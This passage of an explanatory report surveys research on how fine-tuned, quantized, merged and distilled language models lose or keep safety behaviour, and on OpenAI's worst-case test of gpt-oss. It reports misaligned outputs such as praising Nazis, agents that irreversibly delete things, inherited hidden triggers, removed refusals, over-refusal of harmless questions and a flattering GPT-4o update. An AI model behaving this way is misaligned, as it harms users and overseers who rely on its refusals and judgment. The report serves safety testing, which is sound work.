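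They then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers and discarded incoherent ones. About 20 percent of the copy's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. In some of these answers, the copy wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. For a fine-tuned copy of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

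Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. The training data is hard to check because the same 6,000 answers can be harmful or fairly harmless depending on the requests before them.

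A company that had made this copy as a programming assistant would test the copy's code and might find the security flaws, but it would have no reason to ask the copy about Nazis. Repeating the parent's refusal test would not help much either, because the copies generally still refused openly harmful requests. A tester who checked only the intended effect would miss the harm, as with the metabolite M4.

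Testers who use open questions can still miss the problem if they ask them in the wrong form. The copies gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in text formatted as computer code, which resembled their training data. The researchers also made copies that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request.

Other teams soon found the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't depend on the parent's safety training, since Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had never had any. OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside their models and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active in unrelated conversations. At least 75 percent of the code examples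 had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers have begun to look for ways to teach a narrow task without the wider change, by penalising the model for drifting from its original answers.

Most of the training data in these studies came from other models, and it is less clear how often human-written data has the same effect. Eight questions also can't show how much harm a copy would do in use. But the risk is realistic enough to matter when choosing what to test, and even a broad test can miss it if the scores are averaged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The copies became more self-interested and more willing to comply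 with harmful requests, but a single score across all the questions would have missed this because other traits hardly changed.

### Copies of copies

People often quantize a model after fine-tuning it, and quantization can reverse the loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, designed a form of quantization to do this. They record the safe parent's internal activity while it reads harmful and harmless requests, then find a boundary in each layer that separates the two kinds of activity. Fine-tuning blurs this separation, so when they quantize the fine-tuned copy, they choose the rounding settings to restore it.

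The settings for each layer minimise one of two quantities, depending on the request:

harmless request: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful request: λ log(1 + e^(−m))

W and h are the layer's weights and activity before quantization, and Ŵ and ĥ are their values afterwards. The first quantity keeps the layer's output on harmless requests close to the original, so the copy stays good at its task. In the second, m measures how far the activity lies on the harmful side of the parent's boundary, and λ scales the penalty. A harmful request that ends up on the wrong side, at m = −2, has a penalty of 2.13λ, compared with 0.13λ at m = 2.

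In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with 5 percent harmful examples mixed in, to represent a poorly cleaned dataset. The fine-tuned copy had a harmful score of 40.4 percent on a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers' 8-bit quantization method lowered the score to 7.9 percent and hardly changed the copy's general knowledge. The method also worked on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. With clean training data, the harmful score fell from 3.1 to 0.8 percent.

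Ordinary 8-bit quantization isn't designed for this, and these results don't suggest that it would repair a fine-tuned model. The knowledge tests wouldn't show whether the repaired copies had started to refuse harmless requests. Still, a tester who looked only at the fine-tuned copy would have rejected a model that was much safer in the form people would download. Conversely, a fine-tuned model can pass its tests before someone makes a 4-bit copy that refuses less. Changes can also pass between models that share no training examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a student model became misaligned after training on number sequences from a teacher that had learned to write insecure code.

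The last copy in the chain therefore needs its own test. Results from earlier copies can suggest what to look for, but they can't replace that test.

### What the data, the training and the parent can predict

Before fine-tuning, a company that has its own training data could use Wang and colleagues' scores to help it drop the riskiest examples. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples with less computation. The subject of the data is a rougher guide, because the risk can be hard to guess from it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on three datasets, each with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score was 22 percent with school mathematics, 44 percent with Alpaca and 57 percent with SST-2, which teaches a model to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

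The amount of training is a poor guide to how much safety a copy loses. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning damaged refusals as much with 100 examples as with 5,000, but LoRA did far more damage with 5,000. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that more training often made a copy safer again. This is awkward for laws that use computing power to decide who must test a modified model. The size of the change to the weights doesn't determine the loss of safety either. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) studied a multilingual fine-tune that had raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.1 points. Random changes of the same size moved the rate by only 0.3 points, up in one case and down in the other. Kaya's shuffled rounding errors also had almost no effect on average, so in both kinds of derivative the direction of the change seems to matter more than its size.

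A parent model's refusal rate is a weak predictor of how often its fine-tuned copies will refuse. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, after which neither complied with any of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples. The version trained on 256 safety examples complied with 86 percent of the harmful requests, worse than the ordinary model's 75 percent, and the version trained on about 10,000 complied with 60 percent.

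Activity inside the parent model may be a better predictor. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers could eventually use this to choose which questions to ask first. A developer can also fine-tune its own model to find out how bad the results might get, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

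Most people who download a fine-tune have neither the training data nor the full settings. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes them as having to use, block or repair a copy without fully knowing how it was trained. They can still test it with the software from *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which runs seven sets of harmful requests and separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. These tests cover refusals fairly well, but to have a chance of catching emergent misalignment, the tester would also need to ask open questions on unrelated subjects, put some of them in the format of the fine-tuned task, and check the worst answers as well as the average score.

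## Merged and distilled models

Quantized and fine-tuned copies usually have one parent model, so a tester can compare the two directly. A merged or distilled model draws on at least two models, so tests of one parent leave out whatever came from the other. Tests of the parents can also miss problems that neither parent had, because the new model's behavior doesn't always fall somewhere between theirs.

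### Why people merge related models

The internal units of a neural network can change places without affecting what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. Song and Zheng explain that two models trained separately will have settled on different orders, so averaging their weights mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tunes of the same parent keep its order and stay fairly close to it. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, there is a limit on how bad their average can be:

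E(½(θ₁ + θ₂)) ≤ ½(E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)) + (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

E is the model's error on some collection of text, K is the maximum curvature of that error as the weights change, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two lists of weights. The weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04 each differ by 0.20 from 0.50, −0.11, 0.32 and 0.16, so the squared distance is 0.16 and the averaged model's error can exceed the mean of the two models' errors by at most 0.02K. If the models were half as far apart, this limit would be a quarter as large.

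This explains why merges of related models tend to work, but it gives little evidence that they are safe. Refusals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a merge could predict that text about as well as its parents do and still respond very differently to harmful requests.

### Blending a chat model with its base model

Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). The unsafe model can even be the base model, before a developer has trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

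People have good reasons to blend a chat model with its own base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that the training that turns a base model into a chat model makes it badly overconfident. On a set of very hard science questions, average confidence rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent, with little change in accuracy. Mixing in some of the base model reduced the overconfidence and sometimes improved accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4 percent as a base model and 39.8 percent as a chat model, but a blend with 40 percent of the chat model scored 44.3 percent.

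They also tested blends of two models for safety. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and a higher score is safer. A higher score on WMDP means the model has more hazardous knowledge.

| Share of chat model (%) | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
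| 90 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

When the base model made up only 10 percent of the blend, Gemma lost about two thirds of its ToxiGen gain over the base model, and Qwen lost all of its gain. Gemma's instruction-following score barely changed, falling from 77.1 to 76.2 percent. Someone who made this blend to improve calibration and tested only instruction following would have missed the loss on ToxiGen.

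Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed within about four points throughout. This is unsurprising, since the base model already had the knowledge and later training mostly changed its behavior. For this kind of merge, the parents' capability results are therefore a much better guide to the merged model than their safety results are.

The Gemma base model and its first three blends all scored exactly 43.2 on ToxiGen, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every item, so the test may not distinguish well between models like these. Neither test counts refusals, so how the blends would respond to a plainly harmful request is unknown.

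### A merge that refused but could no longer grade harm

A merged model can also lose a safety skill that one of its source models had. In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two in equal shares, using several common methods, including TIES and DARE-TIES. TIES drops the smallest weight changes from each fine-tune and, where the fine-tunes disagree about whether to raise or lower a weight, keeps the change in the stronger direction. DARE-TIES first discards some of the changes at random.

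| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merge: plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge: TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merge: DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Although the merge was nominally equal, the merged model retained the refusal behavior but not the grading behavior. The two fine-tunes had changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, so they did not oppose each other, but the refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in each layer. It had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the grading model. TIES resolved 73.5 percent of the disagreements in favor of the refusal model.

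Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting recognition, which is slightly too strong. The plain average refused 81 percent of jailbreaks but only 19 percent of harmless requests, so it could still tell them apart fairly well. However, it could no longer grade harm on a scale. Guessing among four levels would score about 25 percent, so the merged models probably failed to give a grade most of the time. Still, a merge that was useless for sorting requests by risk would have passed a refusal test.

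The result also depended on the merging method. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, the plain average refused 58.8 percent of jailbreaks, the TIES merge 69.2 percent and the DARE-TIES merge 29.2 percent, although all three combined the same models in the same proportions. Listing a merge's parent models therefore doesn't describe how it behaves, just as the label "4-bit" doesn't describe how a quantized copy behaves.

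### Is a merge at least as safe as its least safe ingredient?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging a chat model with a public base model adds no new risk. Anyone can already download the base model, so they call it a "Safety Floor" and say that any blend of the two is "inherently at least as safe".

The study's own figures don't quite support its claim. All nine Qwen blends scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma blends scored higher on hazardous knowledge than either parent, by about 1 to 2.5 points. The differences are small, and neighbouring blends have nearly the same weights, so these nine results are much weaker evidence than nine separate experiments. But they do count against the word "inherently". The study's main finding is that a blend can be more accurate than both parents, so averaging weights doesn't average behaviour, and safety can also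 fall outside the parents' range.

More seriously, the argument treats safety as a single quantity, although a model must both be capable and comply with harmful requests to cause serious harm. The Gemma base model may rarely refuse such requests, but it followed instructions only 19 percent of the time and solved 16 percent of the hardest problems on a mathematics test. The blend with 90 percent of the chat model scored 76 and 55 percent on the same measures. If that blend also refused as rarely as the base model, it would be more useful to a criminal than either parent. Ruling this out would require refusal tests on the blends.

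The argument that a public merge adds little risk is stronger when applied to people who set out to misuse a model, because they can already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning. It doesn't apply to someone who downloads a merge because one of its parents did well in safety tests, and who would never have chosen the base model. Gemfibrozil and cerivastatin were each on sale before doctors learned how dangerous they were together, and knowing the risks of the more dangerous drug would not have been enough to predict this.

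The merges made by Choudhary and colleagues all refused far more jailbreaks than the weaker of the models they combined, as the argument predicts. The argument may well be a reasonable first guess about refusals, but it is a poor reason to skip testing the merge.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

With distillation, the second parent is harder to see because none of its weights end up in the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which they gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A student trained on that data acquired the trait. This worked mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model.

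It is not fully understood why a shared starting point matters. One plausible explanation is that if the teacher and student started with the same weights, training on the teacher's output would move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student would then also pick up some behaviour that the output never showed. If the student started with different weights, the same training would change it in a different way.

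In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or closing an account was the right action. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a student model, also starting from Llama-3.1-8B, on the rest.

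The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual logins, in which it could delete, archive, suspend or flag things. It chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Part of the increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit, because a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first 16.4 percent of the time. The short training plans had apparently taught that student to act at once instead of looking around first.

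A second test separated the two causes better. In this test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent irreversibly destroyed something.

| Model | Runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 11.2 |
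| Student of the destructive teacher | 33.9 |

This is good evidence that the habit itself passed on, but the size of the effect is uncertain because three students that differed only in random seed chose destruction first in 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 percent of the ambiguous tasks. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, and they scored about as well as the original on general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those things would probably have approved them.

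Inspecting the training data more carefully didn't help. A second language model reviewed the filtered plans and found one suspicious plan in 1,200, and students trained without that plan were no safer. The filter may have contributed to the effect, but it can't be the whole explanation. It removed between 39 and 84 percent of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', so the selection of remaining tasks could itself have carried information. However, Dang and colleagues found the same effect in larger models that lost much less data to the filter.

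They also tried a student from a different family, Qwen2.5-7B. Its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2 to 25.5 percent, but this doesn't establish that a shared base model is unnecessary. Llama's rate rose by 15 points after training on a harmless teacher's plans, and the Qwen test had no such control. The style of the plans alone could easily explain Qwen's rise of 9 points.

### How much of a teacher's weakness passes on

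König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested for a dose response in distillation, meaning whether weakening a teacher model's refusals more also weakens its students' refusals more. They weakened the teacher's refusals by shifting its internal activity away from the direction associated with refusing, by a larger amount at each step. At each step, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a new student on the answers. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each complied with.

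| Size of the shift | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

To compare models, they calculate a transfer ratio,

τ = (S − S₀) / (T − T₀)

where T and S are the compliance rates of the weakened teacher and its student, and T₀ and S₀ are the rates when nobody has weakened the teacher. For Qwen at the largest shift, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three fifths of the teacher's loss. Qwen's ratio rose steadily from 0.32. Llama's stayed close to zero until the teacher was complying with almost everything, and then reached 0.25 to 0.32.

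The Llama results look like a threshold dose, below which a compound does no visible harm. With only 100 requests and one student at each step, a small effect below the threshold could have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether the refusal direction was responsible, since the researchers didn't try shifting the teacher by the same amount in a random direction. The results do show that a teacher's compliance rate poorly predicts its student's. Among teachers that complied with about half of the requests, one had a student that complied with 5 percent and another had a student that complied with 25 percent.

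### Hidden triggers

A model can be trained to behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether such triggers pass from teacher models to student models. For convenience, they trained the teachers to respond to triggers with a harmless behavior, refusing the request. The triggers included an invented word, two arbitrary numbers and a combination of common words, and the teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of requests that contained them.

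The refusal rate depended heavily on the method of distillation. Students trained on text the teacher had written refused 1.72 percent of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.19 percent for models with no such training. Students trained on the teacher's logits, which give its probabilities for the possible next words, refused 20.47 percent on average. One Gemma student reached 85.5 percent, although its training data contained no triggered examples.

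A single sample of text shows only the word the teacher produced, while the probabilities also show which other words were likely, so they can reveal a habit that never appears in the text. Dang and colleagues saw something similar with text alone. Students of their generally destructive teacher picked up its habit, but students of a teacher trained to be destructive only after a trigger phrase did not. The triggered teacher had been trained on fewer destructive examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but both studies suggest that general habits pass through text more easily than conditional ones.

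This is mildly reassuring about students of commercial models whose owners don't reveal the probabilities, but less so for a developer that distils its own large model and has full access to its probabilities. Testers can also miss an inherited trigger if they search only for the teacher's exact refusal sentence. Students that had inherited the trigger refused in their own words, so this search found no cases, even for the student that refused 85.5 percent of the time.

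Mansurov and colleagues also found that knowledge of a test could pass from teacher to student, even through number sequences. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and students trained on the teachers' numbers scored 3.2 points higher on average. That result is shaky because one student gained 3.5 points from the teacher trained on the questions and 2 points from a teacher that wasn't, a difference of three answers on a 198-question test. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a larger school science test, is better. The same student scored 56.3 percent after training on the trained teacher's numbers and 47.4 percent after training on the other teacher's. A student's score on a public test may therefore be inflated even if its developer kept the questions out of the training data.

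### Safe teachers and less safe students

A model distilled from a teacher that refuses harmful requests well won't necessarily refuse them well itself. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use distillation to make three smaller models safer. They trained the models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 jailbreak prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent. The students' rates of unsafe answers follow, in percent.

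| Student | Before | All of the teacher's answers | Only its simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three models became less safe after learning from a teacher that was safer than any of them. Repeat runs confirmed this for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's change could have been due to chance. Larger versions of Gemma (12 billion parameters) and Llama (13 billion) also got worse, each by 7 to 8 points.

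The last column suggests that one cause was o1-mini's careful discussions of sensitive subjects, which made up about a third of its answers. These were safe but resembled harmful answers, and a small model may learn from them to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Removing them made two of the students safer than they had been at the start. But training only on short refusals might also make a student refuse harmless requests, in which case the improvement would be worth less than it appears. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students magnified the teacher's few unsafe answers, but they offer little direct evidence for this.

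Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the teacher may not be the cause. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training three small chat models on Dolly, the collection of harmless instructions. One was plain fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the other also used the probabilities of a larger, safety-trained model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the safety test whose result changed most for the distilled model.

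| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

For Gemma and Qwen, the training itself reduced safety, and adding a safe teacher made almost no difference. Only Llama was clearly less safe with the teacher than without it.

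The format of the training examples mattered more. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When the researchers left these out during distillation, attacks on the Gemma student succeeded 19.2 percent of the time instead of 51.4 percent. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that the teacher's format matters too. The rate was 18.3 percent with markers for the student alone and 16.9 percent with markers for the teacher alone. The large increase appeared only when both had markers, which is also the most natural way to set up the training.

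### Distilled reasoning models

Some of the best-known distilled models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. Like R1, they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Several teams have compared them with other versions of the models they were built on.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these students on five sets of harmful requests. The student based on Llama-3.1-70B showed the largest decline in safety. When the researchers added a line of encouraging reasoning to the end of each request, the attack success rate on one set rose from 7.9 percent in the original to 58.6 percent in the student. Under the same attack, students based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B were safer than their originals. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation generally weakens safety. Most of their results fit that conclusion,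 but they vary widely.

The scoring also makes reasoning models look somewhat less safe, because a response counted as safe only if both the reasoning and the final answer were safe. A student model that considers a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuses can fail this test, while an ordinary model that refuses immediately passes.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looked only at final answers and covered a wider range of behaviour. The figures are average percentages for distilled models and the instruction-tuned models used for comparison.

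| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Toxicity under neutral prompts | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Private data leaked after examples that encouraged it | 96.5 | 49.7 |

After distillation, stereotyping doubled and the student models refused far too many harmless questions, but toxicity hardly changed and privacy improved. No single safety score could describe this change. A tester who expected distillation only to weaken refusals would also have missed that the students had begun refusing harmless questions.

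It is hard to say how much of this came from R1. Li and colleagues point out that DeepSeek started some students from base models that had never had instruction training. If a tester compares such a student with the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, part of the difference comes from safety training that the student never received, not from distillation. A fair comparison uses the exact model that the student started from.

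Different distillation methods can also produce very different students from the same base model. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared R1's students with those of another method, IDA, on how well they handled small, misleading changes to the wording of language tasks. R1's method reduced one base model's score from 56.9 to 2.6. IDA lowered the score moderately for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it for Qwen2.5-14B.

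Deniz and colleagues may overstate the fall to 2.6 by calling it a collapse in robustness. Most of these tasks offer only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far higher. A score near zero suggests that the student often failed to answer in the expected form, perhaps because it was still reasoning. The test also doesn't involve harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

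### Which parent to test

Bad test results for a teacher model are more informative about its student than good ones. The student can pick up the teacher's unsafe habits from data that looks clean, at least when the two share a base model, but it often fails to learn the teacher's refusals even from data that consists of them. A developer who finds that a teacher is destructive or easy to jailbreak should look for the same fault in the student, and should still test the student if the teacher passes every test.

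The model that supplied the starting weights is a better baseline than the teacher for measuring change. A tester can give it and the student the same harmful and harmless prompts, and its responses show which refusals the student started with. The teacher's results help testers choose additional tests. If the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, those tests should include any triggers the teacher is known to have. Testers should also give agents ambiguous tasks in which a drastic action is possible but unnecessary, because the deletion habit barely appeared when the instructions were explicit.

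The tester of a merged model should first check whichever ingredient has had the least safety testing, and base models count as little tested. The tester can also use the model files alone to calculate how far each ingredient's weights have moved from those of their common parent. This distance gives some idea of which ingredient will dominate the merge, but not of whether an ingredient is safe. The tester then has to test the finished merge for every ingredient's safety skills, including any that a refusal test would not measure.

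All of this requires the developer to know what went into the model. A tester can compare a merge's weights with those of likely parents. A student's weights may not show which teacher was used, so its developer should name the teacher, the starting model and whether the student was trained on the teacher's text or its output probabilities. Without that information, a tester has to treat the student as a new model.

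## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can't test every fine-tune, merge and student model that other people will make, but it can try to make the most dangerous derivative itself and test that one. OpenAI did this before 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

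### What OpenAI made and measured

The team worked with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They made one derivative that no longer refused harmful requests, one with further training in biology and one with further training in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with expertise in machine learning, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could retrain gpt-oss substantially but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI did not release any of the derivatives.

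OpenAI tested whether the derivatives reached "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the derivatives with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. In biology, it also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the biology derivative's results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

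| Test | Subject | Expert score (%) | Derivative compared with experts | Derivative compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | 20 | Above | About equal |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80 | Below | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54 | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
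| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4 | Below | Clearly above |

The released model scored about zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, so much of the derivative's gain there came from removing refusals. The derivative beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the derivative averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

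Cybersecurity training made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the derivative did slightly better than the original model, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the derivative 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help, and the two accounts disagree on whether hints changed this. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, rather than from gaps in hacking knowledge.

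An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the percentage of puzzles that the model would solve at least once in k attempts as

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail in the same way. If α is 0.5, for instance, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. They calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching for flaws in their own copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

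OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the derivatives had not reached High in either field. The team also found that another open-weight model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not give the other models the same extra training.

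### The argument from the worst case

Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. If such a bound holds, it might save a great deal of testing. Let R(d) be the danger of a derivative d, and T the most danger that is acceptable. Suppose the developer's own worst-case derivative, d*, satisfies

R(d) ≤ R(d*) ≤ T

for every derivative d that outsiders could plausibly make. Then all of those derivatives are acceptable, and the milder ones need no tests of their own. OpenAI used its result only to help decide on the release, so this general form of the argument goes further than the company did.

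The argument depends on three assumptions that are open to question: that the developer can match what outsiders can do, now and with later tools; that danger depends on capability alone; and that the developer knows where T lies.

### Could outsiders do better?

OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could match. gpt-oss had already had a lot of similar training, so the easiest gains were probably gone. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps, but neither added more than 4 points.

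But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and basic tools. The cybersecurity data included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data, and an outsider might put it back. The team doubted that this would help much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained on twice as much biology-related text. That evidence is indirect, since they didn't try restoring the missing documents.

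The imagined adversary's budget is also hard to interpret. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is within the adversary's seven-figure budget, yet the adversary is assumed to be unable to train such a model. Developing a model costs more than the final training run alone, but expertise seems to limit this adversary more than computing power does.

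Some companies have the expertise to modify a model substantially and no bad intentions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights. OpenAI had ruled such cases out of scope, but they matter because other people could misuse the derivative. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skilled team can publish a modified model that others then only need to download.

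The test was also limited to fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists merging, quantization and distillation among the other changes a rigorous worst-case test should consider. Fine-tuning was probably the right place to start, since quantization, which rounds a model's weights, is unlikely to make the model better at biology, though merging or distillation might.

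### Later tools

A worst-case result describes what people could do with a model when the developer tested it, but the weights remain available for years. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss today can use training data from models that did not exist in August 2025 and better software for running it as an agent. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have made some models much more capable than advertised.

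A developer can withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Bayer could likewise stop selling cerivastatin. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever tools or training methods change materially. For a released model, the results of these tests could at most lead to a warning and inform the next release.

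Improvements to an old open-weight model may matter little if newer ones will soon overtake it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, for example, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss and narrowed its lead in biology. But this argument only concerns how much danger one model adds. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level without any of them looking like a large step.

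### An unpublished limit

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

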